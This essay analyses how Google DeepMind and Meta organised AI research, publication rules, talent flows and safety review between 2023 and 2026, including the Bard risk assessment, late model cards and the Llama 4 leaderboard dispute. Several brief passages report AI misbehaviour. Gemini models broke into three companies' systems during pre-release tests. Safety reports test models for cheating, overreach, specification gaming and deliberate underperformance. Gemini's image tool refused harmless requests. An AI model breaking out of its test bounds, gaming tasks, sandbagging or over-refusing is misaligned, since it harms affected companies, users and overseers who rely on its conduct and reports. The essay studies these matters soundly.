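The merger was hardest on people who had joined to do open-ended science. While the first Gemini was still in development, former employees told Sifted that it was unclear what the merger meant for research far from any product. About two dozen Google employees described the combined unit to Bloomberg Businessweek in June 2024, and PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* summarises their account as one of growing pains. In Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), a former DeepMind engineer says that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

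The AlphaFold team is the clearest example. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the main AlphaFold paper during the previous year. Some moved to Gemini projects, but others continued in scientific work on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, wrote that DeepMind still had a large team applying AI to scientific problems, but there was a sense that science had become less of a priority than it was just before ChatGPT.

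### Stricter rules for publishing

Google began restricting publication before the merger. Dean had run his research department like a university and encouraged people to publish prolifically, but in February 2023 he told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside Google, The Washington Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He told them OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading their papers.

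ChatGPT therefore helped cause both the publication restrictions and the merger. Google would probably have published less even without the merger, and the evidence doesn't show how much the merger further reduced publication.

The rules became stricter again before April 2025, when the Financial Times reported the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers and the extra approvals. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to the extract on Slashdot. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations a competitor could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper now.

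Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a quarrel or give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, even though publishing the work could have made its rival look bad. Either way, the public learned less about a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

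DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Dean had given Patel a fuller explanation a few months before the report. He said that Google might never publish some techniques it considered critical, might put others into products before describing them, perhaps leaving out some details, and would publish others openly. He gave the example of the Pixel phones' night photography feature, which Google released before writing a research paper on it. In the same conversation, Shazeer said that "we do publish a little less".

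This policy is reasonable for a camera feature, which customers can judge for themselves. It works less well for evidence that a model is unsafe, because people need that evidence when deciding whether to rely on the model. Companies also release new models every few months, so after six months a paper may describe a model that few people still use.

Paper counts are a poor check on the researchers' testimony. The Post, citing Google Research's website, reported that Dean's department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, or roughly 120 a year. That count ends in early 2023, just as the restrictions began, so it can't show whether output then fell. Dean said that Google was still presenting many papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as it had in the past. He and the seven scientists could all be right, because an embargoed paper still adds to the total when it eventually comes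 out, and a laboratory can publish hundreds of harmless papers while withholding the few that matter most. A more useful count would separate papers about Gemini's weaknesses from the rest and measure how long each took to appear.

### Who is leaving, and for where

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British company that tracks skilled workers, gave Fortune its figures on the movement of AI researchers. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed people whose jobs are not public. Nolan reports the main results:

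| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Share of recent DeepMind leavers who went there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (spring 2023); about 2 (summer 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

DeepMind is still growing, but it has become easier for rivals to hire from. Its share of such hiring in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki found no steeper fall for any major AI laboratory in any region. The main AlphaFold paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind.

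The ratios exaggerate the difference between companies, because a fast-growing company must have many arrivals for each departure. Suppose ten of every 100 employees leave each company in a year. To grow by 27%, DeepMind would need 37 arrivals for every 100 employees, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. To grow by 152%, Anthropic would need 162, a ratio of 16.2 to 1, even though the same share of its staff left. DeepMind's earlier figure also comes from the quarter of the merger, when Brain's researchers became DeepMind employees. If Zeki counted any of them as arrivals, the fall from 12 to 2 looks steeper than it was.

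Zeki also found that DeepMind was losing ground in language models and systems that combine text with images. These were the specialities of 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number grew even though their share of the staff fell. DeepMind may still have lost experience, which a headcount does not measure.

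Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That is possible, but the data can't show that the rules caused anyone to leave. When DeepMind's ratio stood at 12 to 1, Dean had already told his staff to stop sharing their work. And 60% of recent leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which compete with Google and have their own commercial secrets, so someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would have had better choices.

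The staff whom Nolan interviewed gave several other reasons. Rivals were offering huge pay packages, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could make an employee very rich once the company went public. Many people at DeepMind were frustrated at falling behind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees also said publicly that they had resigned over Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon. To isolate the effect of the publication rules, Zeki would have to compare researchers whose papers Google delayed with similar colleagues whose papers it approved, and only Google has that information.

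### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a title nobody now holds. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to run Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president. He reports to Pichai and is responsible for Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams.

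Dean's departure after 27 years at Google became public the same day. He was starting Discovery Loop, a company to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Alphabet is a founding investor. Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Google said that his departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

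Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the change as Hassabis's own choice. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was close, and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". There is evidence that he had been withdrawing gradually. In June 2025 Kavukcuoglu became Google's chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Pichai (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been handing over Gemini and other consumer work for a year. Kavukcuoglu moved to California during that time, and control of Gemini moved there with him.

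But Google also had commercial reasons to want a change, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer as saying that Google's usual response to something underperforming is "a huge reorg". Hassabis may well have wanted to go at a time when Pichai was content to let him.

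Three DeepMind engineers saw the lack of a new chief executive as a loss of independence and part of a long shift of power from London to California. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said that the company remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Google can keep that promise about daily research and still make the larger decisions in California. The unit's leader now reports to the head of the company that sells Gemini, as Hassabis did. The main difference is that Hassabis had founded the laboratory and won a Nobel Prize, which probably made him harder to overrule.

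Some staff did not miss Hassabis's leadership. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on". A spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

### Whether the merger was worth it

Google got the single programme that Dean had asked for. He told Fortune (2024) that the merged unit had better ideas to build on and could put its computing power into one large effort. Models came out faster, and Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI's "code red" at the end of 2025. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users by then, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, and more than 950 million by August 2026. Google's heavy spending on chips also contributed, as did the deal that brought Shazeer back, for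 which it paid a reported $2.7 billion. But two groups with half the chips each would have struggled to do the same.

Concentration also made Google's mistakes more damaging. An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding. A year later, its best available model ranked behind several competitors' models in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Under Brain's old system, a few researchers could have pooled their credits and worked on coding without a manager's approval, though perhaps with too few chips to get far. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and AI industries, wrote in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. That judgement may be premature, since Google said the same month that it was already training Gemini 4, and Nolan notes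 that the company still has its own chips, a large research staff and products that billions of people use.

The pace has also been hard on people. One engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" said such constant pressure burns people out. Yet employees routinely described DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and very averse to risk. Alphabet's defenders answer that a company with billions of users can't take the chances that a start-up can. Some of the bureaucracy may therefore protect the public, but the layers of approval for papers mostly protect Google. The company could exempt papers on safety flaws from its embargo without revealing the techniques it most wants to keep secret.

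## Google's safety reviewers and its model releases since 2023

Google's safety reviewers have worked in several departments. Some specialised in ethics and human rights, some tried to get weapons advice out of unreleased models, and others policed abuse of Google's products. In January 2024, April 2024 and September 2026, Google moved groups of them between its research laboratories and its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Several of its releases in these years drew criticism.

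### Bard and the altered risk assessment

The Responsible Innovation team checked new products against Google's AI Principles, the ethical rules the company adopted in 2018. Jen Gennai, who helped write the principles, founded the team that year. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes the team's members as experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice who worked with product and engineering teams.

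Google judged whether products were ready for release by scoring them in areas such as child safety and fairness. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Gennai told her team that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Child safety would still need a perfect score, but for fairness "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Alba and Love reported her remarks in an April 2023 Bloomberg story, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*.

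In March 2023, Google was about to open its chatbot Bard to the public. Employees who tried it had found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill. Two reviewers recommended blocking the release. Grant and Weise (2023) reported in the New York Times that Gennai removed this recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Alba and Love also wrote that she had overruled her team.

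Gennai told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

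These accounts can be reconciled, because the senior leaders may have received a longer list of risks than the reviewers wrote, but without the advice to wait. An executive can decide that the listed risks are manageable, but has to openly overrule a recommendation against launching. A waiting list and a disclaimer were sensible precautions for a chatbot that often got facts wrong. But if reviewers are not allowed to object to experiments, managers can avoid objections by calling a launch an experiment.

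### Two moves and a failed image generator

Google split the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reports that about 90% of the team's members moved to trust and safety, the department that polices abuse of Google's products, and 10% stayed where they were. Gennai and another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left the team that month. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* says that trust and safety belonged to the global affairs division.

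Employees doubted that Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, which Pichai had just named as one of the company's top priorities for 2024. Google presented the split as a sign of its commitment to ethical AI. Pichai was more specific in April, writing that Google had recently moved some responsibility teams into trust and safety because it was investing more in AI testing there. Trust and safety staff also know a lot about how people misuse products. But most of the reviewers moved from a small team with one job and a founder to argue for it to a large department with many other duties.

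Within weeks, that department had an emergency involving the image generator that Google had added at the beginning of February to its chatbot, which it was about to rename Gemini. Users soon found that the generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races, and Google stopped it from making images of people on 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that developers had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

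Testers would probably have found the first fault if they had asked for a few historical scenes. There is no evidence that the January split caused them to miss it, and the developers had probably done much of the tuning before the reviewers moved. The reorganisation had its clearest effect after the failure. ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* reports that the failure overwhelmed the department with work, and that a manager asked for volunteers on standby to test the model on urgent topics. Google was cutting jobs in the same department at the time. It said it had long planned the cuts, and one person familiar with them said they did not affect staff working directly on Gemini.

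Google quickly withdrew Gemini's ability to make images of people and did not restore it until late August, starting with paying subscribers.

In his April 2024 memo, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He did not say how many people this involved. He expected the move to clarify who was accountable for what and to improve communication between the people working on models and those working on products. He also announced standard launch requirements for AI features and more red-team testing. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* pointed out that the memo followed the image generator's failure, after which Pichai had promised structural changes and better launch procedures.

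This second move seems to have caused much less protest among staff. The teams affected did varied work. In *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024), for example, the head of a design team describes working on products across the company from inside the research division. Pichai's two moves of early 2024 also fit together reasonably well, since people who studied models went to the laboratory that built them and people who checked products went to a central department.

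### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies promised governments that they would report publicly on the abilities and risks of their most advanced models, and explain what part governments and other outside bodies played in testing them. The following year, Google was still publishing its safety findings late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card.

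Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had tested the model for safety. She said the company had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and would publish one when the model became generally available. But within days of the launch, Google had let anyone use the model for free in the Gemini app.

Google published a short card 22 days after the launch, with little about safety tests. A fuller 17-page version followed on 28 April, over a month after the launch. Google disclosed in this version that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the level that Google treats as dangerous. This information was useful to people who defend computer networks, but they received it after potential attackers already had the model.

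On 29 August 2025, sixty members of both houses of the British Parliament accused Google of breaking its promise on AI safety, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. They also asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

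Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. It told TIME that the UK government's AI Security Institute and companies such as Apollo Research had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google gave the institute access only after the model's release in March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to launch.

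As far as is known, the delay did little harm, and the letter did not show that Google had skipped its own tests. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would still close an important gap. Google kept reviewers from objecting to Bard in 2023 on the grounds that it was an experiment, and gave the same reason in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card. Both times the public could already use the product, or at least join a waiting list for it.

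### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

Google can hold a model back for months. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 but had still not released it in August. The explanations became more specific over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Expected release | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May | June | Google said the model was not quite ready |
| Late June | July | Google wanted more feedback from early testers and more time to tune the model |
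| Mid-July | No new date | The model fell short of Google's internal goals, partly because of its coding |
| 10 August | No new date | Three engineers said Google had not given coding enough priority |

The June explanation comes from a Business Insider report retold in IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). Testers could already use the model on some platforms, and Google was responding to complaints that a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used up its allowance of text too quickly. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report behind the July explanation. The August explanation comes from Nolan, who counted three missed deadlines.

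Ten current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro frustrated engineers, researchers and managers, according to 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). In late June, Google had updated Gemini's training data to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Google also had to satisfy several layers of people before a launch and fit each new model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. In mid-July, the model was only a few weeks past its public June release date, so the report that it was months behind suggests that Google had privately planned an earlier release.

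Safety may have played some part in the delay, since Google was discussing the model's abilities and the industry's safety standards with the US government. Google's spokesperson called these talks productive, and no source blamed them for the delay. All the known explanations concern the model's quality. The episode shows that Google will miss a public deadline when a model compares badly with its rivals, but it is weak evidence that Google would do so because of a safety finding. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed alignment tests, is better evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model for safety reasons.

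A delay for quality can still improve safety if testers can use the extra time, but it can also increase the pressure on the next launch. Google employees worried about losing customers to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the company released three smaller Flash models while its large model was late.

### The move to global affairs

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganisation. Kavukcuoglu had taken over running DeepMind from Hassabis about a month earlier.

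The team's members had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so would not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It said that many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Most of the Responsible Innovation team's reviewers had moved to trust and safety in 2024, so Google may have been reuniting people who did related work. Global affairs also deals with governments, which were asking more questions about dangerous models.

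In April 2024, however, Pichai had moved Responsible AI teams into DeepMind because they would work better near the people who built the models. The group that left may have included some of the same staff, although Google has not published the names. Google could have good reasons for changing its mind. In its statement, it explained the benefit of putting the responsibility teams together, but not how the team would stay close to developers.

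Google's refusal of the transfers is also significant, because it could have let the specialists in weapons risks stay with the researchers if it had only wanted a central department for general questions of responsibility. Keeping the group together helps its managers, and a company cannot let every employee choose a department. But the members who asked to stay presumably knew what access their work needed.

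Moving the reviewers from DeepMind to global affairs might have replaced one source of pressure on them with another. At DeepMind, the leaders responsible for launching Gemini also oversaw the people who tested it. In global affairs, the reviewers' managers do not have to meet launch deadlines. But those managers have to persuade lawmakers that Google can be trusted, and a report that its newest model could help somebody make a weapon would make that harder. They could also take such a report more seriously than a product manager would, because they hear from regulators first.

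### How Google now documents a release

In its responsibility update, Google (2026) writes that experts review every AI launch against its standards and decide whether the product needs more safeguards. It releases models and products in phases across countries to allow time for checks in other languages, and it has stricter rules for users under 18. The update describes the process in general terms, so it does not establish who could stop a particular launch.

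Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and initially showed it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A staged release like this can let defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool, though thirteen days is a short time to repair what they find.

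On the day of the general release, Google also explained its approach to safety in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The main document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), came out the same month and runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 17 for the fuller account of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Much of the report follows Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google assessed Argon against these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also included independent outside tests in each area. Another chapter covers loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. There Google concluded that AI was automating parts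 of AI research but not yet greatly accelerating the whole process.

The alignment tests covered cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether the model had recognised that it was being tested and deliberately performed badly. These questions cannot be answered with a score on a fixed test. The report covers far more than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

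Google now publishes model cards more promptly, partly because of new laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. But Google had already published a model card on the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so criticism of its earlier delay may also have contributed.

It is unclear from the report who tested Argon for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and when. This testing was part of the job of the team that moved from DeepMind to global affairs in September, only about a month before Google released Argon. The team may have finished its tests before leaving, continued them from global affairs, or handed them to colleagues. A thorough report is a good sign that somebody did the work, but most of the preparation for Argon probably took place before the move, so later models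 will be a better test of the new arrangement.

On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a still stronger model that has advanced cybersecurity abilities and can work on long tasks. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November. It was the second frontier model Google had opened to the public within four weeks, after a summer in which the company could not finish one. The two models may simply have been developed side by side, but reviewers had little time between launches.

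In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during pre-release tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done similar things. There is no evidence that moving the responsibility team contributed to Google's incidents. As at OpenAI, a review that began shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

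### Near the developers or apart from them

Reviewers who work beside developers can examine unfinished versions of a model and learn what changed between them. They hear about odd results in conversation before anyone writes a report. If they find a fault early, the developers can often correct it in training, whereas just before a launch the easiest remedy may be a filter or a disclaimer. Reviewers in another department depend on developers to tell them what is worth testing. They could plausibly have missed the fault in Google's image generator, because a tester would have needed to know how developers had tuned the model to know to check whether the tuning had gone too far.

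The same closeness makes it harder for reviewers to object. A reviewer who shares a manager and a deadline with the developers may suffer for delaying the launch, and may come to see the product as the developers do. NASA's safety engineers were in this position before the Challenger launch, and Barkett and colleagues want separate reporting lines for that reason.

OpenAI has repeatedly argued that safety staff should work close to the teams they review when dividing up its safety teams, most recently in the dispute over its Preparedness team. Google used the same argument in one reorganisation and disregarded it in another. Neither company has published a comparison of what its reviewers found before and after a move, so the argument rests mainly on plausible reasoning and staff testimony.

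In Bard's case, the reviewers evidently had enough access to reach a firm conclusion, but their own leader could change the assessment before the decision-makers read it. A rule that reviewers' recommendations must reach the decision-makers unaltered, with any comments from their managers attached separately, would have helped regardless of how close the reviewers were to the developers. Moving them closer or further away would not have solved the problem.

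Reviewers also need standards that executives cannot easily change. Nolan reports that in February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A company may revise its principles, and some people think democracies should have such technology. But reviewers in any department who would once have had to reject a weapons project under that promise could no longer cite it.

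Google could assign testing and approval to different parts of the company. The people who test for weapons risks could stay with the Gemini developers but report to somebody who gains nothing from an early launch. Other reviewers could work in a central department, studying effects that appear across many products, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Global affairs may be a poor choice to approve releases because it also manages Google's reputation, and a committee of the board would be more independent. If Google keeps its present arrangement, it could address much of its staff's objection by guaranteeing the transferred reviewers access to unreleased models and to the developers' test results.

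## Meta: rival research groups and a new laboratory above them

Google ended the rivalry between its two research groups by merging them. Meta created a similar split in 2023, when it set up a product group for generative AI alongside FAIR, its open research laboratory. Two years later, after a failed model launch, it put a new laboratory in charge of both.

### FAIR and the generative AI group

Facebook (now Meta) founded FAIR in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who later shared the Turing Award, to run it. The laboratory worked much like a university department. Its researchers chose long-term problems, published their results and gave away their software, including PyTorch, which AI developers around the world use to build models. This openness helped Facebook recruit scientists who might otherwise have stayed in universities.

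A small team at FAIR, based largely in Paris, built the first Llama language model, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023. The Information reported that year that the team had fought over computing power with other Meta researchers working on a rival model, OPT, and that the dispute had contributed to several departures. Meta's researchers were therefore competing with each other before the company had a separate product group.

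That same month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, created the generative AI group (GenAI), led by Ahmad Al-Dahle, to put the technology into Meta's products. GenAI took charge of Llama from the second version onwards, while FAIR concentrated on longer-term research, including alternatives to language models. LeCun thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR under the same product executive as GenAI so the two would work together more closely.

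Meta has not published how it divided its chips between FAIR and GenAI. Former employees told Fortune in April 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as the company favoured GenAI. LeCun replied that it was more like a new beginning, because FAIR could now concentrate on long-term goals. Both descriptions are consistent with FAIR having lost the company's most important project but kept its scientific freedom.

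GenAI took over Llama with few of the people who had developed the original model. Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper had left Meta, several of them for the French competitor Mistral. When Llama 4 had problems, the company borrowed researchers from FAIR. Yuandong Tian, a research director there, later wrote that managers had asked him in late January 2025 to help rescue the model. Meta laid him off in its job cuts that October.

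The split between FAIR and GenAI did harm mainly by separating experienced researchers at FAIR from the model that mattered most to the company, when they could have given GenAI a second opinion long before January. FAIR was not trying to ship a competing product, so the rivalry did not quite match the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, and there is no evidence that either group cut safety tests to beat the other.

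### Galactica

FAIR had its own failed launch before GenAI existed. On 15 November 2022, it opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a model it had trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. FAIR presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Users quickly got it to write nonsense in a confident scientific style, including a history of bears in space, and scientists warned that it would spread large numbers of convincing falsehoods in their fields.

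The team took the demonstration down after three days but left the model available to researchers. LeCun, annoyed, wrote sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". Sceptical scientists would probably have found the fault in a few hours of testing before the launch. Still, the withdrawal was quick and cheap because the demonstration ran on the company's own servers and had no paying customers.

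OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. It also invented facts, but it stayed online and became enormously popular. The two cases were not entirely comparable, because FAIR had advertised Galactica as an aid to science, where invented references do more harm than in a general chatbot. Still, anyone at Meta who had defended Galactica could reasonably feel that the company had given in too soon.

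### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. According to The Information, it had postponed the release at least twice. During development, the model had fallen short of Meta's targets in reasoning and mathematics. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had embarrassed Meta with a strong open model that was reportedly cheap to train. Meta had also invited developers to its first Llama conference, to be held on 29 April. When someone asked Zuckerberg why he had chosen a Saturday, he said that was when the model was ready.

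Meta advertised that the Maverick version of Llama 4 had scored 1,417 on the public leaderboard LMArena, placing it second. LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and calculates each model's score from the votes. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". It had tuned that version for conversation and did not offer it for download. The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

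LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere and others, then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. Cohere competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of many scores does exaggerate progress. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

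A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post in Chinese by someone who claimed to have resigned from the GenAI group. The post alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's training data to meet their targets. A model trained this way can score well by remembering answers. Al-Dahle said this was "simply not true and we would never do that", a denial that Fortune (2026) repeated when Meta released a later model. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on faults in the software running the model, which outside companies were still adjusting. Nobody has produced evidence that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions.

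LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving Meta, that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun did not work in GenAI, and he was promoting a new company built on a rival approach to AI. But he had been Meta's chief AI scientist and had publicly supported Llama, so the admission also reflected badly on him. His statement is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can inflate its results by choosing the best version for each test without training any of them on the questions.

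Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration because its answers were unreliable, whereas critics of Llama 4 mostly complained about a disappointing model and a misleading score. Meta could not have recalled Llama 4 anyway, because developers had already downloaded it. Meta held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, after engineers struggled to improve it enough, and never released it.

A flattering leaderboard score matters for safety, though it is not itself a safety failure, because outsiders also rely on Meta to say which version of a model it tested for dangerous abilities. Meta described its tests for weapons, cyberattacks and child safety only briefly in the Llama 4 model card, so readers had to trust the company about much of the testing.

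### The memo on talent density

Zuckerberg began asking people outside Meta for advice soon after the launch. One was Alexandr Wang, then the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Witman (2026) recounts this in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, drawing on a podcast on which both men appeared. Zuckerberg summed up the memo's first principle as "you don't need a lot of people", because what matters is "talent density", the average ability of a team's members. The second was a willingness to start again from nothing.

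In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Wang its first chief AI officer. He took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed both FAIR and GenAI. *Life After Llama* reports that it offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that some offers exceeded $1 billion. They think Meta made the Scale deal just to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. If so, some of the money Meta spent to catch up with competitors also went towards hiring people who knew how to test models.

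By August, Wang had divided the organisation into four parts. A small group called TBD Lab, which included many of the expensive recruits, would train the main models, taking over a responsibility that two groups had previously shared. FAIR would supply TBD Lab with ideas, and the remaining two teams would handle products and computing infrastructure.

Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on Llama, published an essay inside the company when he left that summer. The Information reported that he compared Meta's AI culture to "metastatic cancer". He said frequent performance reviews and the threat of layoffs had created fear in a group of more than 2,000 people, few of whom seemed to know or believe in the mission. He also said managers had responded positively and wanted to fix the problems.

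Blankevoort had worked in GenAI, and his account supports part of Wang's diagnosis, since a large group with an unclear purpose will not work well however many chips it has. Meta's next remedy was to cut jobs, although Blankevoort thought that fear of losing their jobs was already harming his colleagues.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 positions in FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would carry more responsibility. His argument has some merit, since OpenAI's small Codex team worked very fast, and a group in which everyone knows the whole model may notice faults that a large one would miss. But some of the conversations that slow a decision are objections to it, and Wang did not explain which conversations he expected to lose.

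Meta also tightened its rules on publishing. The Information reported in October that FAIR's papers now needed an additional review before publication, and that some researchers saw this as an attack on their freedom. LeCun had told colleagues in September that he might resign, partly because of the change. DeepMind had tightened its rules earlier, but the change was a bigger departure for FAIR, because open publication was one of its main purposes.

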